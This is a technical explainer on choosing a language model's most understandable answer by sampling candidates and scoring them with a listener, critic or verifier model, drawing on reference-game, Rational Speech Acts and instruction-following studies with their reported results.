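# Choosing a Language Model's Most Understandable Answer with a Listener or Critic Model

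## What makes an answer legible, and what a listener model adds

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so it can produce many different answers to the same request. People will find some of those answers easier to follow than others. Developers can have a second model score each answer by how well that model can interpret or check it, and then show the person only the answer with the best score.

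Two correct answers can differ greatly in how easy they are to follow. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had people solve problems using step-by-step plans written by language models. In one problem, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws (one point each) and 5 two-pointers in every game, and people had to find her average number of three-pointers per game. One plan was to subtract the season's 60 points from free throws and 150 from two-pointers, convert the remaining 135 points into 45 three-pointers, and divide by 15 games. The other was to divide 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtract 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or three three-pointers. Both plans are correct, but everyone who followed the per-game plan got the right answer on the first try, compared with about 30% of those who followed the season-total plan.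 These figures are rough because each plan in the study had only about seven users on average. Most people, choosing beforehand, had picked the season-total plan as more helpful.

### Three meanings of legibility

Researchers use "legible" and similar words ("readable", "clear", "understandable") to mean at least three different things, and the basketball plans already show the difference between two of them.

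One part of legibility is comprehension, and its natural measure is accuracy, the share of readers who recover what the text means or act on it correctly. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) measured this by giving 4,563 people either an original text or a version simplified by a language model, then asking multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised accuracy by about 4%. Taking the text away before the questions lowered accuracy by up to about 9% for readers of both versions, so comprehension depends on the reader's circumstances as well as the wording.

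Another is checkability, meaning how reliably a reader accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI use "legibility" in this sense in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They measured how accurately people under time pressure could judge whether a solution to a school maths problem was right, and they acknowledge that this is one of many possible measures.

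Legibility can also mean ease, or whether people find a text simple or pleasant to read. Ratings and preference votes measure this. The old readability formulas, which mostly count syllables and sentence lengths, measure even ease poorly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares eight such metrics with human judgements of how readable plain-language summaries are. Six of them, including the widely used Flesch-Kincaid grade level, correlate with those judgements at less than 0.3.

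Three replies to the basketball question show how the three meanings can rank the same answers differently. One is the single word "Three," another is the full working, line by line, and the last is a friendly sentence: "She got most of her points from free throws and two-pointers, and added a few threes a game." A reader who wants the number can get it from "Three" or from the full working, but not from the friendly sentence. A reader who wants to check the number needs the working, because with only "Three" they would have to do the whole calculation themselves. The working is probably the hardest of the three to read.

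The gap between ease and comprehension also appears across larger sets of questions. Balepur and colleagues collected two plans for each of 300 questions and compared the plan people preferred with the plan that made them faster and more accurate. The majority preference matched the more helpful plan for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. People did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so differing tastes don't explain the result. Correctness didn't guarantee comprehension either. In 100 failed attempts by people and a software agent on some of the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly.

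So anyone who wants to pick "the most understandable answer" has to decide which of these things to pick for.

### The parts of the system

The *generator*, also called the speaker or the prover, is the model that writes several answers to one request. Each answer is a *candidate*. A *listener model* reads a candidate and interprets it by picking out an object, following an instruction or answering a question. Its success is a proxy for a human reader's. A *critic* reads a candidate and judges its quality or correctness, and a critic trained specifically to predict correctness is a *verifier*. Roughly, a listener model suits someone who cares about comprehension, and a verifier someone who cares about checkability.

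*Reranking* means ordering finished candidate answers by a score and showing the top one. The simplest way to do this is *best-of-n selection*, which means generating n candidates, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score.

One way to choose an answer without a second model is to show the reader the most probable candidate under the generator. The generator already assigns a probability to every word it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so this would take almost no extra computation.

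Ranking answers by the generator's probability favors short ones. If every word has probability one half, a 20-word answer has a probability of about one in a million, and ten more words of explanation make it a thousand times less probable. Dividing out the length is easy, but a deeper problem is that the probability measures how likely a writer is to produce the text, when what matters is how likely a reader is to interpret it correctly. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, ranked image captions by the generator's probability alone and got captions that were "fluent but generic". A caption that suits a hundred pictures is probable for each of them but doesn't help a reader tell them apart.

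Text that is predictable to a language model may still be hard for people to read. Psycholinguists have found that words take more effort to read when they are hard to anticipate, but a reader's expectations differ from a model's. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026) used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to colour each word of an administrative decision by its *surprisal*, which is higher when the word is less probable in its context. Stock phrases such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits" came out as highly predictable, although a plainer wording was available. GPT-2 was trained on a great deal of official prose that the citizen who receives the letter has not read. The paper demonstrates this on a sample text, with only a limited manual check on others and no test of readers, so it suggests a risk without measuring it. Still, there is no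 obvious reason why boilerplate would be less predictable to a model trained on more legal text.

### The reference game

Researchers needed a setting in which comprehension has a right answer, so most of the early work uses the *reference game*. A speaker and a listener look at the same small set of items, and only the speaker is told which one is the target. The speaker describes the target, the listener picks an item based on the description, and both win if the listener picks the target. Andreas and Klein used pairs of pictures, with a model as the speaker and people as the listeners.

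Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2020), in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, turned the game into a scoring rule. Each item was a set of three colour swatches, and a description's score was the probability that a listener model gave to the target after reading it. Suppose the target is dark blue and one of the other swatches is light blue. The description "blue" is true and grammatical, but it fits both swatches. "Click on the dark blue" identifies the target. They point out that "blue dark on click the" might work just as well, in which case the rule gives it equal credit. The score measures only comprehension, so someone who also wants good grammar or a polite tone has to add those separately.

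To test the rule, they had people write descriptions that were deliberately good, ambiguous or misleading. The scores from their better listener model correlated with these categories at 0.58, compared with 0.70 for human listeners playing the game. They also tried older metrics, which compare a text's wording with reference texts written by humans. The best of these, METEOR, had a correlation of 0.48.

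### Rational Speech Acts

The theory behind this comes from the study of human conversation. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) proposed a mathematical account of how people play reference games. Later work calls this account the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework. The online textbook chapter *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* works through the idea with three objects (a blue square, a blue circle and a green square) and four words.

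It begins with a *literal listener*, who knows what each word means and otherwise guesses evenly among the objects that fit. The probability of each guess is then:

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The speaker chooses words by predicting this listener. Someone who wants to point out the blue circle could truthfully use "blue" or "circle", but "blue" succeeds only half the time and "circle" always does. In symbols, the speaker S picks a word w for an object o with probability

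S(w | o) ∝ exp(α · [log L(o | w) − C(w)])

where L(o | w) is the entry in the table, C(w) is the cost of the word (a long phrase costs more than a short one), and α sets how strictly the speaker goes for the best option. With equal costs and α = 1, the speaker's choice follows the table directly: "circle" gets twice the weight of "blue", so it comes up two times in three. With α = 4 it comes up about 94% of the time. As α grows without limit the speaker always takes the word that works best on the listener.

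At that limit, the rule is best-of-n selection. If n candidate answers replace the four words and a trained listener model replaces the table, the speaker's rule becomes a reranker.

The full theory adds one more layer, a *pragmatic listener* who infers what the speaker meant by considering why they chose that word. When this listener hears "blue", the blue square seems more likely, since a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which word a speaker would use, or on which object a speaker meant. The theory's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the bets on words and 0.99 with the bets on objects.

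Those figures are less conclusive than they look. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) points out that reasoning about the speaker could identify the object in only about 17% of the original trials. In the paper's three new experiments, a literal listener combined with a measure of which objects catch the eye predicted people's choices as well as the full theory did. Speakers did choose informative words, but listeners rarely reasoned backwards from that choice. This is fairly good news for reranking, because a reranker uses only the speaker's half of the theory, which is consistent with these results, and needs only a literal listener to do so.

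*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) takes the scheme beyond toy examples and uses it as a template for systems built from several language models. One model drafts candidate messages, another simulates how the audience would react to each, and the system recommends the draft that gets the best simulated reaction.

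### Reranking or training

An RSA speaker has to predict the listener's response anew for every utterance, and a reranker similarly has to generate and score n candidates for every request. The alternative is to train the generator to write legible text on its first attempt. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* optimises a speaker directly for success with a built-in listener model, and the trained speaker quickly produces effective, concise descriptions. Kirchner and colleagues also trained their generator, rewarding it for solutions that were correct and that a smaller verifier rated as convincing.

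Training a captioner on reranked captions does not always reproduce the benefit of reranking. Andreas and Klein trained a new captioner on captions that their reranker had selected. People identified the right picture from its captions 69% of the time, compared with 66% for the ordinary captioner and 83% for reranking itself. Andreas and Klein suspected that either their small network could not learn the skill, or the randomly paired training pictures were too easy to tell apart for the network to learn it from them.

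Reranking and training also fail in different ways. A reranker can only choose among the answers the generator writes, so if all n candidates are muddled, the reader gets the least muddled one. But because reranking leaves the generator unchanged, developers can replace the listener model when the audience changes, and can rerank the output of a model whose internals they can't access. The rejected candidates also remain available for inspection. Training changes the generator and therefore every later answer, and it can reinforce bad habits that the listener model happens to score highly.

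### The assumption underneath

Both methods rely on the assumption that people will correctly interpret a text if the listener model does. Newman and colleagues state their version of this assumption openly. Their score counts every misunderstanding as the speaker's error, so the listener model has to be accurate, but no listener, human or machine, is perfectly accurate.

The assumption can fail in at least three ways. A listener model may have too much knowledge; one trained heavily on legal boilerplate, for example, may easily interpret a letter that baffles its recipient. A model with too little knowledge may give a low score to a text that any person would follow. A model's scores may also depend on quirks of wording that mean nothing to people. Andreas and Klein worried that a speaker optimised hard against an imperfect listener could produce sentences that no longer resemble human language.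 The assumption held for Kirchner and colleagues, who found it "surprising" that solutions that were easier for small models to check were also easier for people to check.

Balepur and colleagues tested a version of the assumption directly. They had an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, carry out the same plans as their human participants. The plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people on 57% of the maths questions and 63% of the trivia questions.

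## Sampling candidates, scoring them and choosing one

The first RSA systems had to consider every message a speaker might send, so researchers wrote small grammars and listener models by hand and worked only in toy domains. In 2016 Andreas and Klein learned both from ordinary picture captions instead. Recent work with large language models uses much the same method with stronger models.

### Sample, score, keep

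In their reference game, each target picture came with one other picture, the *distractor*. In principle, the best description is whichever sentence gives the listener model the highest probability of picking the target. Nobody can try every sentence. An efficient search can't assemble the best one word by word either, because the listener model scores whole sentences and its score doesn't break down into a contribution from each word. Andreas and Klein got round this by letting the generator propose sentences and the listener model choose among them:

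1. Draw n captions from the generator, which sees only the target picture.
2. Give each caption to the listener model along with both pictures, and record L, the probability that it picks the target.
3. Combine L with S, the probability of the caption under the generator, and keep the caption with the highest score.

The score is

score = S^λ · L^(1−λ)

where λ, the *speaker weight*, is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the listener model counts, and at λ = 1 only the generator does. L favours captions that contain enough information to find the target. S favours captions that people might plausibly write, which also discourages saying too much.

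The generator isn't given the distractor, so only the choice in step 3 can adapt the caption to it. For one picture in the paper, the system chose a caption that mentioned Mike's baseball bat when it had to distinguish the picture from one distractor, and a caption that mentioned a snake when the distractor was different.

The training data came from a collection of 10,020 clip-art scenes featuring two characters, Mike and Jenny, with up to six captions per scene. People had written each caption for a single scene, with no distractor in mind. The listener model is a network that turns a caption and two scenes into vectors, computes a score for each scene given the caption, and converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to one. To train it, Andreas and Klein paired each captioned scene with another drawn at random and adjusted the network to give the captioned scene a higher probability.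 This didn't require examples of people playing the game, but randomly paired scenes usually differ in many ways, so the training probably included few pairs of similar scenes.

### The speaker weight

An invented example shows what λ does. Caption A is fluent but vague, B is less common but specific, and C is a garbled string that happens to make the listener model more likely to pick the target.

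| Caption | S | L | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | **0.20** |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.90** | 0.05 |
| C | 10⁻⁹ | 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.65 | 10⁻⁹ |

With no weight on the generator, the garbled string, C, scores highest. At λ = 0.02, B's low probability barely lowers its score, because 0.05 to the power 0.02 is 0.94. C's probability is so much lower that the same exponent cuts its score by a third. B scores highest for every λ between about 0.002 and 0.32, and above that the vague caption does. A very small weight on the generator is enough to remove nonsense because nonsense is millions of times less probable than ordinary text, while two sensible captions may differ in probability by only a factor of about four.

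Andreas and Klein found something similar with real captions. They drew ten captions for each of 100 pairs of scenes, had people judge all 1,000 for fluency and accuracy, and worked out which caption each value of λ would select. Accuracy was highest at λ = 0, but the sentences were somewhat disfluent. At λ = 0.02, average fluency was 4.8 out of 5, the same as for the generator alone, and accuracy had hardly dropped. For one pair of scenes, the selected caption was "a hamburger on the ground" at λ = 0, "mike is holding the burger" at 0.1 and "the airplane is in the sky" at 0.2.

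Sampling already filters out some of the bad captions that λ is meant to remove. The generator would write caption C about once in a billion attempts, so a pool of 100 will almost never contain it. In practice, λ is mostly needed for milder faults, such as a clumsy sentence or a missing verb.

The value 0.02 suits short captions and will not carry over to long answers. Taking logarithms turns the score into a sum:

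log score = λ · log S + (1 − λ) · log L

Log L stays in a fairly narrow range, while log S falls with every extra word. Raising L from 0.50 to 0.95, which would be a large gain in comprehension, adds only 0.64 to log L. Suppose one answer takes 100 words and another takes 300 because it explains the same thing in smaller steps, and each word has a probability of about one half. The extra 200 words lower log S by 139, which is a penalty of 2.8 at λ = 0.02. The short answer would then win even if its L were 0.06 and the long answer's were 0.95.

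A λ tuned on captions therefore penalizes explanations severely for their length. In this example, the longer answer has an L of 0.95 against 0.50 for the shorter one, but it wins only if λ is below about 0.005. Developers can either lower λ or divide log S by the number of words. Dividing changes the scale of this term, so they would have to retune λ, preferably on answers as long as the ones they intend to show.

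The same difficulty comes up wherever a method combines the probability of a whole text with another quantity. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes a way to pick a varied set of good answers, and it too raises the generator's probability to a power, 1/T, before weighing it against variety. In the version that always returns the top-scoring set, T ranged from 1 to 500, so the exponent could be as small as 0.002. With a larger exponent, the most probable answer and its near-copies would fill the set.

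### How people did with the captions

For the final test, Andreas and Klein fixed λ at 0.02, drew 100 captions per target, and asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to pick the scene the caption described. They used 200 pairs of scenes that differed in up to four objects and a harder set of 200 pairs that differed in exactly one.

| System | All pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 64% | 53% |
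| Captioner trained to contrast two scenes | 69% | 58% |
| Reranking with a listener model | 81% | 68% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time, so on the hard pairs the generator's own captions barely helped people, and with the reranked captions people were still wrong about a third of the time. Some of those errors probably came from the generator. If two scenes differ in only one object and none of the 100 captions mentions it, even a perfect listener model has no good caption to choose.

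The number of samples made a large difference. On the development set, used for tuning, people picked the right scene 66% of the time with one caption per target, 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. This flattening is roughly what simple probability would predict. If a fraction p of the generator's captions would work, a pool of n contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 5%, that is 40% with 10 captions and over 99% with 100. Beyond that point, more samples add little, and a large pool gives the listener model more chances to mistakenly rate a bad caption highest.

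A breakdown by difficulty helps to explain why Andreas and Klein could not train this skill into a single captioner. The captioner they trained on reranked captions beat the ordinary generator by 2 to 10 points on pairs with two, three or four differences. On pairs with a single difference, it scored 44%, compared with 50% for the generator and 64% for reranking. This fits one of their explanations, that the training pairs were too easy. A model trained on pairs with many differences has little need to learn to find the only difference. The subsets are small, though, and Andreas and Klein judged the overall gain over the generator negligible.

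They also tried a shortcut that needs no listener model, which was to give a captioner a list of only the objects that appear in the target and not in the distractor. This reached 78% on the ordinary development pairs and 69% on the hard ones, compared with 83% and 73% for reranking. Most of the benefit evidently comes from knowing what differs between the two scenes. But the shortcut requires an exact list of the objects in each scene, and no comparable list exists of what a reader might misunderstand in an explanation.

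### Better listeners or better searches

The improvement from 66% to 83% needed both a large pool and a listener model that could choose from it. In *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of the two. The task was to write a sentence explaining why a photographed bird belongs to one species and not a similar one. They collected 3,161 combinations of a photograph, its species and a similar species, with five human-written explanations for each. They scored the generated sentences with CIDEr-D, which measures overlap with the human-written ones and gives extra weight to distinctive phrases like "red beak".

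When they drew ten sentences from the generator and let a trained listener model choose, the score was 14.7. Choosing at random gave 13.4. They also built a listener without any training, by asking how much more probable a sentence is for the target species than for the rival:

f(s) = log [ p(s | target) / p(s | rival) ]

Both probabilities come from the generator. This listener scored 13.9, so training a separate listener improved the score by less than a point. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2, so this small gain is probably real.

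The untrained listener's score also does break down word by word, so Vedantam and colleagues could use it while writing the sentence. They used *beam search*, which builds a sentence one word at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best partial sentences at each step. To score each possible next word, they divided its probability for the target species by a power of its probability for the rival. A black-throated blue warbler and a black and white warbler both have white bellies, so "white" is likely for either bird, and the division lowers its score relative to "blue", which fits only the first.

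This search scored 18.5 on the test set when it kept ten partial sentences, while reranking ten finished samples scored 15.8. Reranking matched the search when it had 100 samples. Vedantam and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was sampling rather than the listener's ability to discriminate.

That conclusion is plausible for their task, but it is based on overlap with reference sentences, and a sentence can help a reader without resembling any of them. They also tested people on a different set of photographs. People picked the right photograph 89% of the time with captions from the guided search and 75% of the time with ordinary captions. When the photographs were especially similar, the figures were 74% and 53%. The test had no reranking condition, so it can't show whether readers would benefit from replacing a reranker with a guided search.

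A guided search can also produce sentences that the generator would almost never produce on its own. When Vedantam and colleagues weighted discrimination heavily, they got repetitions such as "green green green". With an unrelated photograph as the distractor, one caption began with "biker" four times in a row. Reranking degraded less as λ fell, since it could only choose among sentences the generator had already generated.

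Zarrieß, Buschmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding, Fast and Slow*, measured this drawback in a captioner that writes one letter at a time and uses a listener model at every letter. They generated captions for 1,000 photographs and had a separate listener model pick each target from three similar pictures. At the strictest setting, the separate listener picked correctly 70% of the time, up from 54% for ordinary captions. Overlap with human captions fell from 0.78 to 0.48 on a version of the CIDEr scale. The captions repeated more words, and the number of words absent from the training data rose from 0 to 199. One caption read "two brown hornes grazing in a fenced grassy field".

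Part of the fall in overlap may be harmless, because the human captions in that comparison described photographs in isolation and a caption that singles out a photograph should differ from them. That doesn't explain the misspellings and repeated words. Zarrieß and colleagues found a compromise by consulting the listener only at the first letter of each word, where most of the choice between words happens. Accuracy stayed at 67%, overlap recovered to 0.61, and only eight unknown words remained. No people judged these captions, and Zarrieß and colleagues caution that stronger word-level models may behave differently.

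### Candidates from large language models

A large language model can now fill both roles from a prompt, with no training on captions. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this in a party game. The speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. The listener has to guess the number from the clue. "Early winter" might stand for 75. The method takes 32 clues from a language model and weights each by S · L, which ranks them as the formula above would at λ = 0.5. It then draws one clue in proportion to those weights, whereas Andreas and Klein always kept the top one. Giving S and L equal weight is workable here because a clue is only a few words long.

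The clues came from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, and people guessed the numbers. Reranking reduced their average error from 15.5 points to 11.9, or from 14.2 to 11.6 when the model reasoned step by step before giving each clue. With clues written by people and filtered to keep the best for each number, the error was 9.0. When the model did the guessing, its error was 7.7 with reranked clues and 9.9 with the human ones. So reranking helped people, but by less than you would expect from the model's own guesses. Choosing from 32 clues also worked better than choosing from 10, although only a model judged that comparison.

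A model that does better as a listener than as a speaker can reject a poor answer that it was not able to avoid writing. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares models in both roles on three tests of pragmatic competence, and many of them do better as listeners. On one test, for instance, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-8B had very low accuracy as speakers and moderate accuracy as listeners. There are exceptions, including a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a listener, largely because it did not follow the required answer format.

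### Getting candidates that differ

Modern generators share the old captioners' weakness of producing samples that resemble each other. After a model's initial training on raw text, developers use *post-training* to teach it to follow instructions and give good answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced how this affects the variety of answers from 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and used similarity of meaning to estimate how many were really different. The estimate was about 3.4 before post-training and 1.8 afterwards. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the final figure was 1.3.

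Some of that loss is welcome, since many of the lost answers were wrong. On GSM8K, one version's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 56% to 93%. But correct answers also became more alike, by an amount that varied by task. *PRISM* (2026) summarizes other recent studies in which repeated solution patterns limited the benefit of drawing more samples.

How much this hurts a legibility reranker depends on whether it has to choose between wordings or between routes to the answer. Karouzos and colleagues found that wording stayed as varied or became more varied even as meaning converged, so a reranker choosing the plainest phrasing of one explanation may still have plenty of candidates. But if readers need a different route, as they did in the basketball problem with its per-game and season-total plans, sixteen rewordings of the season-total plan will not help. In the formula for n samples,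 p for the better route may have fallen close to zero.

Raising the *temperature*, which makes improbable words more likely, is one remedy, but it brings in bad words along with good ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that 14 language models concentrate probability on a few good next words, followed by a long tail in which good and bad words are mixed. A higher temperature moves probability into that tail, while cutting the tail off removes good words as well as bad. The damage compounds over a long answer. If a cautious cutoff discards a tenth of the valid continuations at each of 20 points, only 12% of the valid answers remain reachable. Larger models did somewhat better on this measure, but not reliably.

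Another approach is to stop drawing candidates independently. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compare ordinary parallel sampling with asking for n answers in a single reply and with asking for one answer at a time while showing the model its earlier answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, ask the model for several answers at once, each with a probability. They attribute the loss of variety to post-training on human preferences, because people tend to favour familiar text.

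The stated probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many. With a limit of 50 answers, Llama 8B covered 79% of them using the original verbalized-sampling prompt and 89% using the plain request. Such questions differ greatly from a request for different explanations of one thing, so the comparison is evidence against asking for probabilities more than against asking for lists in general.

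When a model writes its candidates as a list, the probability of the third answer depends on the two before it, and the model may have written it because it had already used the more likely ones. To get an S that is comparable across candidates, a developer has to use the generator to score each answer again as a reply to the original request alone.

Another approach is to sample a large pool of answers in the ordinary way and then select a smaller set from it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* does this by representing each answer as a vector whose direction encodes its meaning and whose length encodes its quality. The method favours sets whose vectors enclose a large volume, which happens when the answers are good and differ in meaning. When answers are of equal quality, the chance of choosing a pair is proportional to 1 − c², where c measures how similar the two vectors'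 directions are. A pair with c = 0.5 is therefore nearly eight times as likely to be chosen as a pair with c = 0.95 (0.75 against 0.10). On GSM8K, this made the chosen sets more varied and barely changed the chance that a set contained a correct answer.

Thinning the pool could also save money. Each candidate requires one generation and at least one call to the listener model, which sometimes costs more than the generation. With an open-weight listener model, a developer can often read L directly from the model's output probabilities. Some commercial services don't provide those probabilities, so *On the Same Wavelength?* estimates the listener's distribution from 32 repeated guesses. At that rate, a pool of 32 candidates needs 1,024 listener calls for one request. Running the calls in parallel reduces the wait but not the cost. The work of selecting a varied subset grows only in proportion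 to the size of the pool, so a developer could draw 100 answers, keep the ten that differ most, and pay for listener calls on only those ten. However, the clearest answer may be dropped before scoring because it closely resembles another one.

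## Listener models that carry out the text or recover its source

In a reference game, the listener model only has to pick an item from a short list, but most requests don't come with a list. When someone asks for directions, for example, nobody has listed all the places where bad directions might leave them. Some listener models therefore carry out an instruction, and the score depends on where they end up. Others read a text and try to reconstruct the material that the generator was describing.

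| | Following | Reconstructing |
|---|---|---|
| The generator describes | a route or other series of actions | a record or source text |
| The listener model reads | the candidate, along with its surroundings | the candidate alone |
| The listener model produces | its own series of actions | a guess at the record or source text |
| Score | probability of the intended actions, or similarity between the two routes | probability of the true record or source text |

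### Following an instruction

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) extended reranking from captions to multi-step instructions in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*. One of their four tasks, SAIL, takes place in virtual hallways with patterned floors and a few objects. In the other three, the reader has to make five changes to a small world: pouring and mixing coloured liquids (Alchemy), moving figures (Scene), or adding and removing shapes (Tangrams).

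The generator turns a series of actions into sentences. The listener model does the reverse, so a candidate's L is the probability that it would carry out exactly the intended actions. Fried and colleagues combined L with S using the same formula as for captions, except that their λ is the exponent on L, so a larger λ gives L more weight instead of less.

They took 20 candidates from a beam search, which had worked better than random sampling in early experiments. They reranked one sentence at a time, keeping the best of 20 first sentences before generating 20 second sentences. A five-sentence text therefore requires scoring only 100 candidate sentences, although choosing one of 20 at each step allows 3.2 million different texts. Sentence-by-sentence reranking is possible only when a text divides into steps and each step has a right outcome.

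Workers on Mechanical Turk then carried out the instructions in simulators. Each task had 50 series of actions, with three workers for each.

| Task | Generator alone | Reranked | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 63% | 75% | 73% |
| Alchemy | 29% | 75% | 83% |
| Scene | 31% | 69% | 78% |
| Tangrams | 60% | 88% | 66% |

The gains on the last three tasks are so large partly because mistakes compound over five steps. If every step were equally hard and nobody recovered from a mistake, 29% success on Alchemy would mean getting each step right 78% of the time, and 75% success would mean 94%. A moderate improvement in each sentence can therefore more than double the share of people who finish correctly.

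On Tangrams, people did better with the reranked instructions than with those written by other people. In one example, the reranked instruction specified where to add a shape back, while the human writer's and the generator's did not.

Reranking uses extra models, and combining models often improves results whatever the method. To rule out this explanation for the gains, Fried and colleagues repeated the test with ten models on each side. Reranking still improved results by 12 to 44 points.

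They had tuned λ using BLEU, which measures word overlap with instructions written by people, but BLEU was a poor guide to how well people could follow the generated instructions. On SAIL and Alchemy, reranking lowered BLEU slightly but raised people's success by 12 and 46 points, respectively.

### Recovering the source

Unlike directions, a description or summary usually gives the reader no instructions to carry out, but a listener model can still be used to infer what the text was about. Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019) tried this with restaurant descriptions and news summaries in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*.

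One restaurant record described a cheap, family-friendly coffee shop called Fitzbillies, with English food, a riverside location and a customer rating of 5 out of 5. The ordinary generator wrote, "Fitzbillies is a family friendly coffee shop located near the river." This sentence is true and fluent, but it leaves out the food, price and rating.

Shen and colleagues compared two ways of detecting such omissions. A *reconstructor* reads a complete candidate and predicts every entry in the record. L is the probability that it predicts them all correctly, so the sentence above scores poorly because it doesn't indicate the price. For summaries, the reconstructor is a summariser trained in reverse, to produce the source sentence from a summary sentence.

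The alternative is to invent a distractor, which turns the task back into a reference game. For a restaurant, the distractor is a record that blanks out every field the real record fills and fills in every field it lacks. The distractor for Fitzbillies listed only a location near Burger King. For a summary, the distractor is the previous sentence the system selected from the same article. Shen and colleagues used the generator's own probabilities as the listener and consulted them at every word, as Vedantam and colleagues did for birds.

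| | Reconstructor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener works out | the whole source | which of two sources is the real one |
| When it scores | after the candidate is complete | at every word |
| Restaurants, BLEU (generator alone: 66.5) | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| Summaries, METEOR (generator alone: 20.4) | 20.6 | 21.7 |

The reconstructor did better on restaurant descriptions and the distractor did better on summaries, though most of the differences are small. Shen and colleagues also counted how often the restaurant descriptions stated each fact, and the reconstructor raised the count for every kind of fact. With distractors, they could emphasise a particular fact by blanking out only that entry in the distractor. This raised mentions of food from 88% to 100%, but mentions of family-friendliness only from 50% to 57%. The count required an exact match, so it missed paraphrases.

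Shen and colleagues did not test human readers. Their results show that the chosen texts contain more of the source, which helps only if people can find it. A reconstructor would score a bare copy of the restaurant record very highly, and probably also a sentence that crammed in every entry. Reconstruction is an especially odd way to judge summaries, because a summary is supposed to leave things out and the candidate that leaves out least tends to score highest.

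### A ready-made listener

Fried, Shen and their colleagues trained their listener models on the same data as their generators. This takes work for every new task, and the listener may learn the same weaknesses as the generator. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Ou, Krojer and Fried, 2023) instead uses CLIP, an existing model that measures how well a text matches an image.

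Ou and colleagues had a generator write a caption that would pick out one photograph from ten very similar ones. The listener, CLIP, scored how well the caption matched each photograph, and a formula turned the ten scores into probabilities. They applied this while the caption was still being written. At each word, the generator proposed 256 partial captions, and the method kept the 16 with the best combined scores from the generator and listener.

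They also tried reranking complete captions with CLIP. ALBEF, another image and text model that they used as an independent judge, picked the right photograph 65% of the time with these captions, compared with 77% for the word-by-word method and 54% for ordinary captions. People saw only the word-by-word version, so the evidence for reranking complete captions comes only from ALBEF.

Given captions written by people, CLIP found the right photograph only 48% of the time. Yet using it as a listener raised people's own accuracy from 49% to 66%. A listener model can be wrong about many captions and still be useful if it tends to give higher scores to the captions that people can use.

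The same experiment shows that a model's success can be badly misleading. Ou and colleagues compared CLIP with a method that has no separate listener, the guided search that Vedantam and colleagues had used on birds. For both methods, they chose the λ that gave ALBEF the highest accuracy. They then reran the guided search with a λ that made its captions about as fluent as the CLIP ones.

| Captions | ALBEF's accuracy | People's accuracy | Fluency out of 5 |
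|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.2% | 48.7% | 4.8 |
| CLIP as listener | 77.3% | 65.7% | 4.1 |
| Guided search | 77.5% | 54.0% | 3.6 |
| Guided search, set for fluency | 73.2% | 63.7% | 4.5 |
| Written by people | 74.2% | 81.7% | 4.8 |

ALBEF was more accurate with the guided search's clumsy captions than with captions written by people, but people understood the clumsy captions only about half the time. Making the search's captions more fluent lowered ALBEF's accuracy by 4 points and raised people's by 10. CLIP still leads the guided search by 2 points, but with a sample of only 100 sets of photographs, that difference could easily be chance. CLIP's clearer advantage is that developers could set λ automatically without ruining the captions.

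### Finding a good answer and recognising it

Reranking can give a poor result because the pool had no good candidate or because the listener model ranked a worse one higher. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé (2023), in *Define, Evaluate, and Improve Task-Oriented Cognitive Capabilities for Instruction Generation Models*, developed a way to distinguish these causes. They define *search capability* as the ability to produce a good candidate within a few attempts, and *pragmatic capability* as the ability to pick the best candidate by predicting how people will interpret each one.

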